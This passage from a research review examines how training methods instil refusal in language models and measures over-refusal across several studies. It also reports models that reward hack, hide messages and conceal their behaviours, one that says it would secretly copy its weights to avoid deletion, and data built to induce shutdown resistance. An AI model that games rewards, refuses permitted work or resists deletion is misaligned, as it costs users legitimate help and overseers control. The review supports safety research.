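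Several of Kim and Kim's experiments support this account. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning to the end of the reply reduced the Llama model's over-refusal from 61% to 40%, although the training text was almost the same. Replacing the single stock sentence with 15 different ones instead reduced it to 45%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons raised over-refusal from 29% to 56%. That phrase has nothing to do with safety, but in this training set it appeared only before replies that withheld help, so it could work as a refusal sentence.

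Kim and Kim then chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each. They included the stock sentence only in replies to harmful requests containing the chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and the other replies gave only reasons. The Llama model trained with the stock sentence on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% for the model trained only on reasons. The rate fell from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 80% to 70% for "drug".

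Answers to harmless "money" questions fell by a larger amount, from 60% to 36%, but most of that fall cannot come from the chosen word, because they also fell to 42% in all four of the other Llama variants. The stock sentence therefore seems to have had some general effect as well as one tied to the chosen word. With 50 questions per word, the smaller differences could be chance.

The researchers also removed individual words from prompts and observed how the probabilities for the first word of the model's response changed. On XSTest prompts, they judged that the Llama model trained on reasons depended mainly on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of 79 cases. The model trained on both parts did so in 7, and in 48 it depended mainly on an isolated risky word. They assigned these labels by hand, so the labels support the behavioural results but would be weak evidence on their own.

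More stock refusals made the problem worse. As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on the stock sentence alone went from refusing 52% of the safe prompts to refusing 84%. Its compliance with harmful requests was already low, and fell from 3% to 1% on one test set and from 2% to 0% on the other. On the log-odds scale, refusal rose by about 1.6 on the safe prompts and 1.1 on the first harmful set, although the second figure is rough because of rounding. The extra examples made the model more likely to refuse in general, with no sign that they helped it tell safe requests from harmful ones. The model trained on reasons barely changed, refusing 29% of the safe prompts with 256 examples and 30% with 2,048.

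### A narrower template with a different result

A fixed template does not always cause over-refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, a chat model, on about 7,000 refusals in five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. The refusals all used one of 14 handwritten replies. Each reply declined warmly, offered a step for calming down or seeking help, and pointed to outside support. The researchers added a generated reasoning passage before each reply.

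Refusal rose from 90.6% to 100% on new requests from the same five areas. On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 17.1% to 0%. The model's refusal of safe XSTest prompts fell from 13.2% to 3.6%, although Kim and Kim's results would suggest heavy over-refusal. Its refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts also fell, from 59% to 17%.

Barmina and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse within its training areas and generalised poorly outside them. That may be right, but the 0% on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, is some evidence against it. Different judges scored SORRY-Bench and XSTest. SORRY-Bench's judge would mark a sympathetic reply with a helpline number as safe because it gives no harmful help, while the XSTest judge might not count it as a refusal. When the researchers read replies from their own test set, they also found that the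 model sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as crises, which is unexpected given the 3.6%. Labelling the XSTest replies by hand would help show whether the model refused less often or only worded its refusals differently.

### Safety tuning and knowledge tuning

Models also learn to decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist, a model should say that it does not know. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three chat models to do both. Knowledge tuning taught them to decline questions they could not answer reliably, and safety tuning taught them to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless look-alikes. The order of the two made a large difference to how many safe XSTest prompts the models refused:

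| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning suppressed many kinds of answers. The Llama model declined 82% of the factual questions in one benchmark, up from 31%, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 66% to 35%. When knowledge tuning came first, the model declined 41% of the factual questions and kept its maths accuracy.

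Son and colleagues suggest that safety tuning broadly suppresses answers before knowledge tuning can make refusal more selective, but the single-stage results do not fit that explanation well. Safety tuning alone lowered over-refusal in all three models, while knowledge tuning alone raised it in Llama and Qwen. In those two models, the final stage explains most of the difference. Knowledge tuning produces many refusals when it comes last, and a final stage of safety tuning, whose data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, removes them. Starting from a safety-tuned model added 15 percentage points in Llama and 11 in Qwen to the effect of knowledge tuning alone, so the earlier stage also mattered somewhat.

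Gemma's results were different. Neither stage alone brought its over-refusal rate below 68%, but knowledge tuning followed by safety tuning brought it down to 32%, and mixing the data from the two stages had about the same effect. The final stage alone cannot explain the drop, because safety tuning by itself left the rate near 80%.

The differences between training orders are more reliable than the absolute refusal rates. Son and colleagues report that the original Gemma model refused 83% of the safe XSTest prompts, while Kim and Kim report 24% for the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two studies report refusal rates of 12% and 87% on harmful AdvBench requests. Differences in prompts or judging could explain these gaps, but the gaps are so wide that comparing figures across the two studies is unwise.

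The practical lesson for developers is to retest for over-refusal after any training that teaches a model to decline, even if the model is learning to decline questions it can't answer rather than harmful requests. Mixing the knowledge and safety data avoided most of the over-refusal, but the resulting models were less accurate on general tests than models tuned first on knowledge and then on safety.

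### Comparing training objectives

Preference training includes examples of what to avoid, so it could in principle make refusal more precise than SFT does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning before each safety decision, and a form of preference training called odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

ORPO adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss. For a request $x$ with a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, it minimises

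$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens, used so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, set to 0.1 in this study.

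Suppose a model gives a refusal an average probability of 0.6 and a robbery plan 0.5. Their odds are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and ORPO's penalty before weighting is 0.51. If training lowers the plan's probability to 0.2, the ratio rises to 6 and the penalty falls to 0.15. The SFT loss alone has no term for the plan. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no second copy of the original model for comparison, so developers can apply it directly to a base model in one stage.

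All the models started as base models. In the results below, "attacks" are harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Many of these requests use tricks such as role play or encoding to get past refusal. Over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest prompts that a model refused.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT attacks | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
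| | WildJailbreak attacks | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | StrongREJECT attacks | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | WildJailbreak attacks | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrongREJECT attacks | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | WildJailbreak attacks | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
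| | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT led to the most over-refusal in every model and gave the weakest protection against StrongREJECT attacks. ORPO blocked the most attacks but still refused about a third of the safe prompts. Adding reasoning hardly helped against the WildJailbreak attacks, but it reduced over-refusal in all three models, sharply in Gemma. This reduction fits Kim and Kim's finding that training on reasons teaches a finer distinction than training on a stock sentence.

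Some of ORPO's advantage against attacks could come from its larger amount of safety data. The researchers used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts for the two SFT methods. ORPO needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, so for ORPO they used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

The researchers also measured over-refusal by phrase matching, so Gemma's 0.8% after SFT with reasoning is low enough to deserve a check by hand.

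General ability also fell. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO, while random guessing would score about 25%. Gemma also scored lower after SFT with reasoning and after ORPO than after plain SFT, but Qwen scored highest after SFT with reasoning. With only 200 questions, small differences are unreliable. Reasoning also takes more compute each time the model is used, because the model writes more before it answers.

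Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe the trade-off as a trilemma between refusal that does not depend on a few fragile parts of the model, safety that does not reduce general ability, and mistakes that small targeted edits can correct. No method they tested achieved all three in every model. They did get a fairly encouraging result by shifting the ORPO-trained Gemma's activations away from refusal, which cut its over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while successful WildJailbreak attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

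### Is selectivity the hard part?

Fine-tuning easily raises the refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests. In Kim and Kim's experiments, 256 examples were enough to bring base models to roughly 90% refusal or more on both harmful test sets, whatever the form of the reply. The evidence that the rate itself resists fine-tuning is stronger for disguised requests. After plain SFT, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's Llama model still gave harmful answers to 48% of WildJailbreak prompts and to 65% of a small set of StrongREJECT requests framed as role play.

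It is harder to train a model to refuse only harmful requests. After training on the stock refusal sentence, alone or with reasons, Kim and Kim's four models refused between 44% and 69% of safe requests that resembled harmful ones. Plain SFT in the comparison of objectives gave 36% to 62%. The toy models whose refusal spread from one task to another showed the same pattern. In these experiments, training on a small dataset achieved nearly all of the target refusal rate but also caused over-refusal.

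But several results count against the idea that refusal is inherently unselective. Kim and Kim found that Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 7% of AdvBench's harmful requests and refused 15% of XSTest's safe prompts. Their own Llama model, trained on 256 examples in which the reasons for refusing named the requested action, answered 4% and refused 20%. The log-odds of refusal differed between harmful and safe prompts by 4.3 for Meta's model and 4.6 for theirs, so training on 256 examples separated these two test sets about as well as Meta's full training did. With the usual form of refusal, a stock sentence followed by reasons, the difference was 3.4.

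Developers also set the balance differently. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused only 4% of the safe prompts but answered 69% of the harmful ones. Its gap was just 2.4, so its low over-refusal doesn't indicate good selectivity. Yu and colleagues report a more useful improvement from restricting safety training to the refusal neurons they had found. Refusal of harmless requests fell by 58% on average compared with ordinary training, and harmful answers fell too.

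Another approach is to train a model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, instead of training it to either answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a proposal from OpenAI, argues that refusal training is brittle because it focuses on the user's apparent intent and not on whether the reply would be unsafe. It reports that the new approach gave better safety on requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, and similar safety on openly malicious ones. If asked about bank security, such a model could explain the general principles and leave out details that would help a robber. A test that counts only refusals would score some of these replies badly.

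The evidence therefore suggests that refusal is hard to install selectively when the training refusals are short and repetitive and the data contains few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It is noticeably easier when the refusals give specific reasons, or when the model also learns to answer harmless requests of this kind. None of these experiments used equally close look-alikes to train another behaviour that depends on judging the request, so they do not show that refusal is harder to confine than other such behaviours.

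## Training on documents and other indirect sources

Training on written refusals can teach a model little more than when to start a stock sentence, so a developer might try a less direct method. The developer could train the model on documents that describe an assistant turning down harmful requests, or train it to hold moral views and let it work out what to decline. Both methods might succeed in teaching a tone of voice or an opinion and still fail to teach refusal.

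The cleanest test would be to train some copies of a model on documents about refusal and others on the same number of documents about another behaviour, such as flattery, then compare the gains. A search found no such study, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments with different models, data and measures.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closest to a side-by-side study, measuring refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the same trained models. The researchers injected a signal into the model's activations during supervised fine-tuning and removed it before testing. Depending on the signal's sign, the model became more or less sycophantic on 400 test prompts, but its refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests did not consistently change with it. The main training data had no refusals written for the purpose, so the result shows that refusal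 doesn't automatically change with a related trait, but not how it would have changed if the training had targeted it.

### Fourteen behaviours from two kinds of text

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the *AuditBench* models, which cover an unusually wide range of behaviours, on either documents or demonstrations. The main set started from Llama 3.3 70B and used the same LoRA settings throughout. To produce the documents, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and a smaller Claude model expanded it. For the demonstrations, a version of Claude trained to comply with all requests acted out the behaviour.

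The 14 behaviours fall roughly into three groups:

| Where the behaviour should appear | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In most conversations | Flattery, self-promotion, growing enthusiasm, encouraging emotional attachment, deferring to users who are wrong |
| On particular subjects | Scepticism about AI regulation, loyalty to Russia's interests, invented citations on AI safety, defending the dignity of objects, concern for animals |
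| In particular tasks or for particular users | Cheating on impossible coding tests, planting flaws in reward functions, hiding messages in synthetic data, uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers |

The concern for animals is the closest of these behaviours to refusal of harmful requests, though none of them is refusal itself. A model with this concern withholds information when a user might harm an animal, which, like refusal, requires it to recognise a harmful purpose.

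To measure the strength of a behaviour, the researchers ran 50 scenarios on each model and counted the responses that a judge scored at 5 or more out of 10. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. However, the researchers had also trained all of these models not to confess to their behaviours, and that training included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so the "document-trained" models had seen demonstrations too. Sheshadri and colleagues do report that documents alone were enough to induce a behaviour in a model prompted as PRISM-4. The scenarios covered only cases where the behaviour should appear, so the results include a target rate but no counterfactual rate.

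In another part of the study, an auditing agent (a model that questions another model to discover hidden behaviour) identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts using ordinary conversation. Half of those attempts were on document-trained models, so at least 28 of those 32 succeeded. This suggests the concern was easy to detect, although an agent could notice it without ever seeing the model withhold anything.

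Before the training against confession, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on over half of the test prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the models trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably. Documents seem to give a model a description of itself that it can repeat. That description is useful to an auditor, but the model may not act on it.

### Refusals that follow from stated views

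An informal experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model tested whether a model that has learned to state moral views will also refuse requests because of them. Base models may have learned ordinary chatbot refusals from the web, so the researcher chose views of the Catholic Church that ordinary chatbots do not hold.

The training data consisted of 6,000 questions and answers. Of these, 45% were ordinary factual exchanges and 45% were answers from a Catholic point of view, for example on why God permits hell. The remaining 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question or a lack of live information. No answer in the data declined a request on moral grounds. The researcher then tried about 40 requests that a Catholic assistant would probably decline, and repeated the experiment with variations:

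| Training data | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Catholic views, ordinary answers and non-moral refusals | 80% |
| Catholic views and ordinary answers only | 17% |
| An invented religion's views, ordinary answers and non-moral refusals | about 60% |

The Catholic model with the best result refused only 8% of 40 requests unrelated to Catholicism. In log-odds, that is 3.8 lower than its refusal rate on the requests it was supposed to refuse, which is respectable selectivity for a model whose fine-tuning data contained no moral refusals.

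Without the non-moral refusals, the model deflected or half-answered another 17% of the requests but usually helped, sometimes while restating its Catholic standards. It seems to have learned what to disapprove of but not to refuse. A model trained only on answered questions also learns that an assistant always answers.

The invented religion, Gramenism, worships grass and condemns monoculture. Pretraining text contains no refusals on Gramenist grounds, so the model could not have copied them. The Gramenist model was trained on 12,000 examples instead of 6,000 and still refused less often than the Catholic model. In one failure, it supplied a recipe for single-grain bread because it had associated the bread with Gramenism as something followers love, rather than something their religion forbids.

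With 40 requests per test, the margin of error on the 80% is about 12 points, but the gap between 80% and 17% is too large to be chance. The researcher did not consider the automated judge especially reliable. A model trained on the ordinary answers and non-moral refusals, without the religion, would be a useful control, because any model that had learned to decline might refuse some of the test requests.

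This is the best evidence that refusal can arise from indirect data. But the data were conversations in which the assistant spoke in its own voice, so they were closer to demonstrations than a magazine article about an assistant would be. A chat model that already refuses some requests has the habit the Mistral model lacked, so documents about values might have more effect on it than on a base model, though no experiment here tests this.

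### Beliefs that do not reach behaviour

Training on documents can change what a model says is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of the documents matter. The researchers began with poor documents that contradicted one another, made their point vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise them one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and direct greatly strengthened the implanted belief, while making them look more realistic had much less effect.

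The effect on behaviour is less reliable. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, an informal study, trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about a fictional event of 2027, in which a respected research consortium concludes that the most advanced language models count as moral persons. The trained model scored highly on tests of belief, which included open questions, tasks that touched on the claim indirectly, and a debate in which another model tried to talk it out of its view.

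The researcher then compared the trained model with the original in seven scenarios, running each about five times with a model as interviewer. The largest change came in an interview about the welfare of AI systems. The trained model called itself a moral person and said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, even though the story applied to 11 specific future models that did not include Qwen.

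The two models behaved much alike in five workplace scenarios that also involved conflicts between people and AI systems, such as an order to delete a long-running system that had said it wanted to continue. The researcher suspects that the trained model needed a cue such as the year 2027 to trigger the belief. In the remaining scenario, the trained model made up the results of software tools, which made the comparison hard to interpret. On short questions about an AI that had stolen from its user, sympathy for the AI rose from almost nothing to 38% after training. Putting the story in the original model's prompt, without training, raised it further.

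A model trained on articles about an assistant that refuses to help with robberies might explain that policy when asked about it, but still help a user who asks how to commit a robbery without mentioning the policy. Refusal has to work for requests like this, which don't resemble the articles.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more worrying failure, in an experiment on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in RL can become misaligned in unrelated ways, for instance by going along with harmful instructions. Developers can largely prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, which means stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect if models were trained on them beforehand.

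Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and repair flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably. It kept this view under hostile prompts and in debate, and it approved of its own hacked solutions more than the original model did. They then used RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a model had to cheat to pass.

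The documents made the outcome worse. Runs that started from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and bad conduct, even though they changed its stated opinion.

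The same method worked when it did not contradict anything the model had already learned. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to answer ethical questions in a consequentialist way, judging actions by their results. Learning to hack does not normally make Llama more consequentialist, but it did after training on these documents. They conclude that documents on this scale can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. They tested only one model, one RL environment and LoRA training, and they acknowledge that the line between new and old associations is a simplification.

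If this explanation is right, how well documents can teach refusal depends on what the model is supposed to refuse. A chat model already tends to decline requests for help with a robbery, so documents saying that it does would reinforce an existing association. Documents about an assistant that declines tax questions would have to overcome a strong habit of answering them. This is an extrapolation from an experiment on reward hacking, which did not test either case.

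Adding chats may matter more than improving the documents. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that documents, combined with questions about character during SFT and RL, can reduce the side effects of training a model to comply with every request. But Jose and Stastny note that the documents in that study did not improve alignment more than the chat training alone, and that models trained with the documents were more misaligned under particular conditions. This fits Google DeepMind's impression from its work on Gemini that it was the chats that made the traits robust.

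### The same kind of text earlier in training

Documents might have more influence if a model is trained on them before it is trained to be an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers added generated articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved well in one version of this text and badly in another. A further model was trained on text with most discussion of AI removed.

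The test presented two possible actions in each of several thousand scenarios and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned one. Some scenarios had matching documents in the training data. Others came from textbooks and had none:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
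| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good documents had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. It also persisted after SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Timing made little difference. In a separate comparison, the misaligned action rate was 13.2% when the model saw the documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% when it saw them only at the very end.

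These figures come from a small model choosing between two written actions, and the researchers did not use RL or repeat the training with different seeds. They also found that ordinary safety training slightly raised the misalignment of the model trained on good documents. They attribute this to a difference in content, since the documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety training dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. This suggests that the two lessons are partly separate, and that a model can learn from documents not to seek power without learning to refuse requests for help with a bank robbery.

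In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the approach on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. During *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, one copy was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

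On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. All three scored much higher to begin with, which left less room for the good documents to help. OpenAI also found that the harm from the bad documents tended to fade during post-training.

On tests less similar to the documents, the models no longer ranked in the expected order. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on most of the chat tests, including one of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for model conduct. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while a test of concern for people's long-term welfare favoured the one trained on bad documents. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests in which the models acted as agents, all three had about the same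 average score.

The team plausibly suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, and that this mattered more than whether the AI in the story behaved well. If so, an improvement after document training is weak evidence that the model has learned the specific conduct in the documents, and a control set describing the opposite conduct would be worth the extra work.

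Results are somewhat better for resistance to harmful requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text using a written set of values. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, some with the reflections from the start and others with them only during midtraining, then gave them all the same chat training.

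Models trained with reflections resisted attacks on eight sets of harmful requests better than models trained without them, and they did not refuse harmless requests excessively. Adding reflections only during midtraining was enough to get this result, and worked as well as or better than adding them from the start of training. Deeper changes, such as which values a model put first in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, required early reflections. On one measure of risky choices in these dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones.

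Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusal that the models later learned in chat training. About 10% of the prompts in that training concerned safety, so the models also saw direct examples. The experiment is good evidence that indirect text can support refusal training, but weaker evidence that indirect text can replace it. *Beyond Safe Data* found that safety reflections reduced successful attacks on a base model before any chat training, which suggests that they have some effect of their own.

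Some developers leave refusals out of this stage on purpose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training text about concern for animals that targets underlying values and avoids explicit refusals. The researchers argue that such values are consistent with later fine-tuning and so should be less likely to disappear. The argument is reasonable, but in the Catholic experiment, teaching values without any examples of declining rarely led to refusals.

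### Learning from descriptions of what not to do

A document about refusal has to mention something the assistant does not do. This could be a problem because fine-tuned models can be surprisingly bad at learning that a statement is false.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents presenting each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after the text warning that the story was fabricated. After fine-tuning on these documents, a large Qwen model answered questions as if the claims were true. The table shows how often it did so, averaged over the claims except where noted:

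| What the model read | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 2.5% |
| Training documents presenting the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings around them | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents saying that the event "did not" happen (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt and without training | 15.3% |

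The model could interpret the warnings when they appeared in a prompt, but training on them barely reduced its belief in a claim, even when there was a warning before and after every sentence about it. Labelling the claims as fiction did not help with a smaller Qwen model either. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", did help.

Even with that wording, in one case a model that had read many times that an invented man was *not* a dentist sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, although it denied that he was one when asked openly. Excluding the words about dentistry from the training loss cut this error from 7% to 1.6%.

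Mayne and colleagues also looked into why the warnings fail. They trained a model on the warned documents while also training it to deny the claim in chat. The model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted the documents just as well as a model that believed it. When they stopped the chat training but continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again. So a model can learn the documents while treating the claim as false, but ordinary training moves it away from that solution. They describe this as a bias towards representing claims as true, and do not explain where it comes from.

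The problem affects behaviour as well as facts. The researchers took conversations in which an assistant behaved badly and began each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. One Qwen model trained on them became misaligned at a rate similar to that seen without the warnings, but some other models did not.

That study did not test refusal, so its relevance here is an inference. A document that gives a complete robbery plan under the words "an assistant must never write this" has the form that failed, and training on it could teach a model the plan. The sentence "The assistant declined to explain how to rob the bank" has the form that worked, in which the negative meaning is part of the sentence itself. The Gramenist model's mistake about bread shows how a model might learn a prohibition as a mere association.

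There is also evidence that the difficulty is manageable. The good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Although they mentioned a lot of bad conduct, they made the models much less likely to choose it. Negation neglect therefore seems to be a reason to write documents about refusal carefully, but only weak evidence that they will fail.

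### Data with no visible link to the behaviour

Training data can also change a behaviour without mentioning it. In *subliminal learning*, a *teacher* model with some trait generates text unrelated to it, and a *student* model trained on that text acquires the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect usually depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. For example, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

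Most demonstrations of subliminal learning have involved traits that a one-line prompt could also produce. A conditional behaviour is a harder case and more similar to refusal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained a student model on number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names or French.

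The student learned the rule weakly but applied it selectively in this test. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that were not in the teacher's training data. A rule for refusal might transfer less well, because a harmful purpose is much harder to recognise than a woman's name.

Some skills and habits transferred more strongly. Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% by training it on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, although the teacher reached 95.2%. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The results depended on the set-up, and several became stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities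 for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the tokens it wrote.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned a teacher on one type of task, such as giving advice or summarising, and used it to train students on harmless prompts. The teacher largely determined where the student became misaligned, and the choice of text determined how misaligned it became. Students became misaligned even when they wrote all of the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it. Misalignment also spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic.

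Conversely, an aligned teacher restored alignment in misaligned students. This is encouraging for developers who want to pass on good conduct through ordinary text, but Askin and colleagues measured whether answers were safe, truthful and helpful, without separating out refusals.

A larger collection of examples gives a better idea of which behaviours models readily pick up from indirect training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets that look like normal training data but produce an unexpected behaviour, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Developers have also met this problem in practice, when data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest.

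Some of their methods search for effective data directly. One describes possible datasets in words, generates and tests them, and repeatedly edits the most successful descriptions. Another trains a model to rewrite real examples so that they push another model towards the behaviour. The remaining methods come from research on subliminal learning. One of these takes an ordinary dataset and scores each prompt $x$ and response $y$ by

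$$s(x,y) = \log p_M(y \mid x_{\text{sys}}, x) - \log p_M(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_M$ is the probability that a teacher model gives to the response, and $x_{\text{sys}}$ is a prompt telling the teacher to show the target behaviour. A response that becomes twice as likely under this prompt scores 0.69. The method keeps the highest-scoring examples. Each may look innocent on its own, but the method relies on their combined effect.

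The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. It used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but many of the datasets also worked on larger models and on models from other families. When AI researchers read a sample of the datasets and predicted a behaviour that each would cause, they were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

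The subliminal methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours, while the methods that searched for data directly succeeded for both. This comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues gave the methods very different amounts of computing power. The standard for success was also low, since a dataset counted if the trained model's average score rose clearly above the original's and at least three of its responses showed the behaviour. The collection therefore shows that unrelated-looking data can nudge many behaviours, but not that it can install them at the rates a developer would want from refusal.

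### How far the evidence supports the claim

Refusal is plausibly hard to install through indirect data, but most of the evidence comes from studies of other behaviours. Training on documents works best when the test resembles the documents, and training on unrelated text works best for simple preferences. There is good reason to expect difficulty with refusal, because it has to appear in conversations that look nothing like an article about AI, and only when the request is harmful.

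However, they apply equally to any behaviour that depends on judging a request. The one experiment that looked directly for untrained moral refusals found many, though its training data had to include a small share of non-moral refusals. A developer training on documents would do well to add some conversations in which the assistant declines, and to expect the documents to widen or reinforce that behaviour more than create it.

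It would take a matched experiment to tell whether training on documents has trouble instilling refusal in particular or conditional behaviour in general. A researcher could choose a subject that a chat model normally discusses, such as gambling, and write one set of documents about an assistant that declines to help with it and another about an assistant that answers questions about it in French. Training the same model on demonstrations of each behaviour would show what direct training can achieve. If the documents instilled the French answers but not the refusals, the difficulty would be specific to refusal. If they instilled neither while the demonstrations instilled both, the model would have difficulty learning any conditional rule from a description.

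## Choosing which character shows the behaviour

Training text always attributes a behaviour to a character, such as the assistant in a chat, the fictional PRISM-4 or a model with Catholic views. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests therefore has to choose which character refuses them in the training data. Recent experiments suggest that this choice affects what the model learns.

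### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names and clearly states an idea from earlier writers about where an assistant's behaviour comes from, and surveys the evidence. In this account, pretraining text is by and about all kinds of people, and a model has to represent the aims and habits of a character in a story to predict what that character says next. Post-training then narrows down which character answers the user. A person chatting with an AI system is therefore mostly dealing with one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes.

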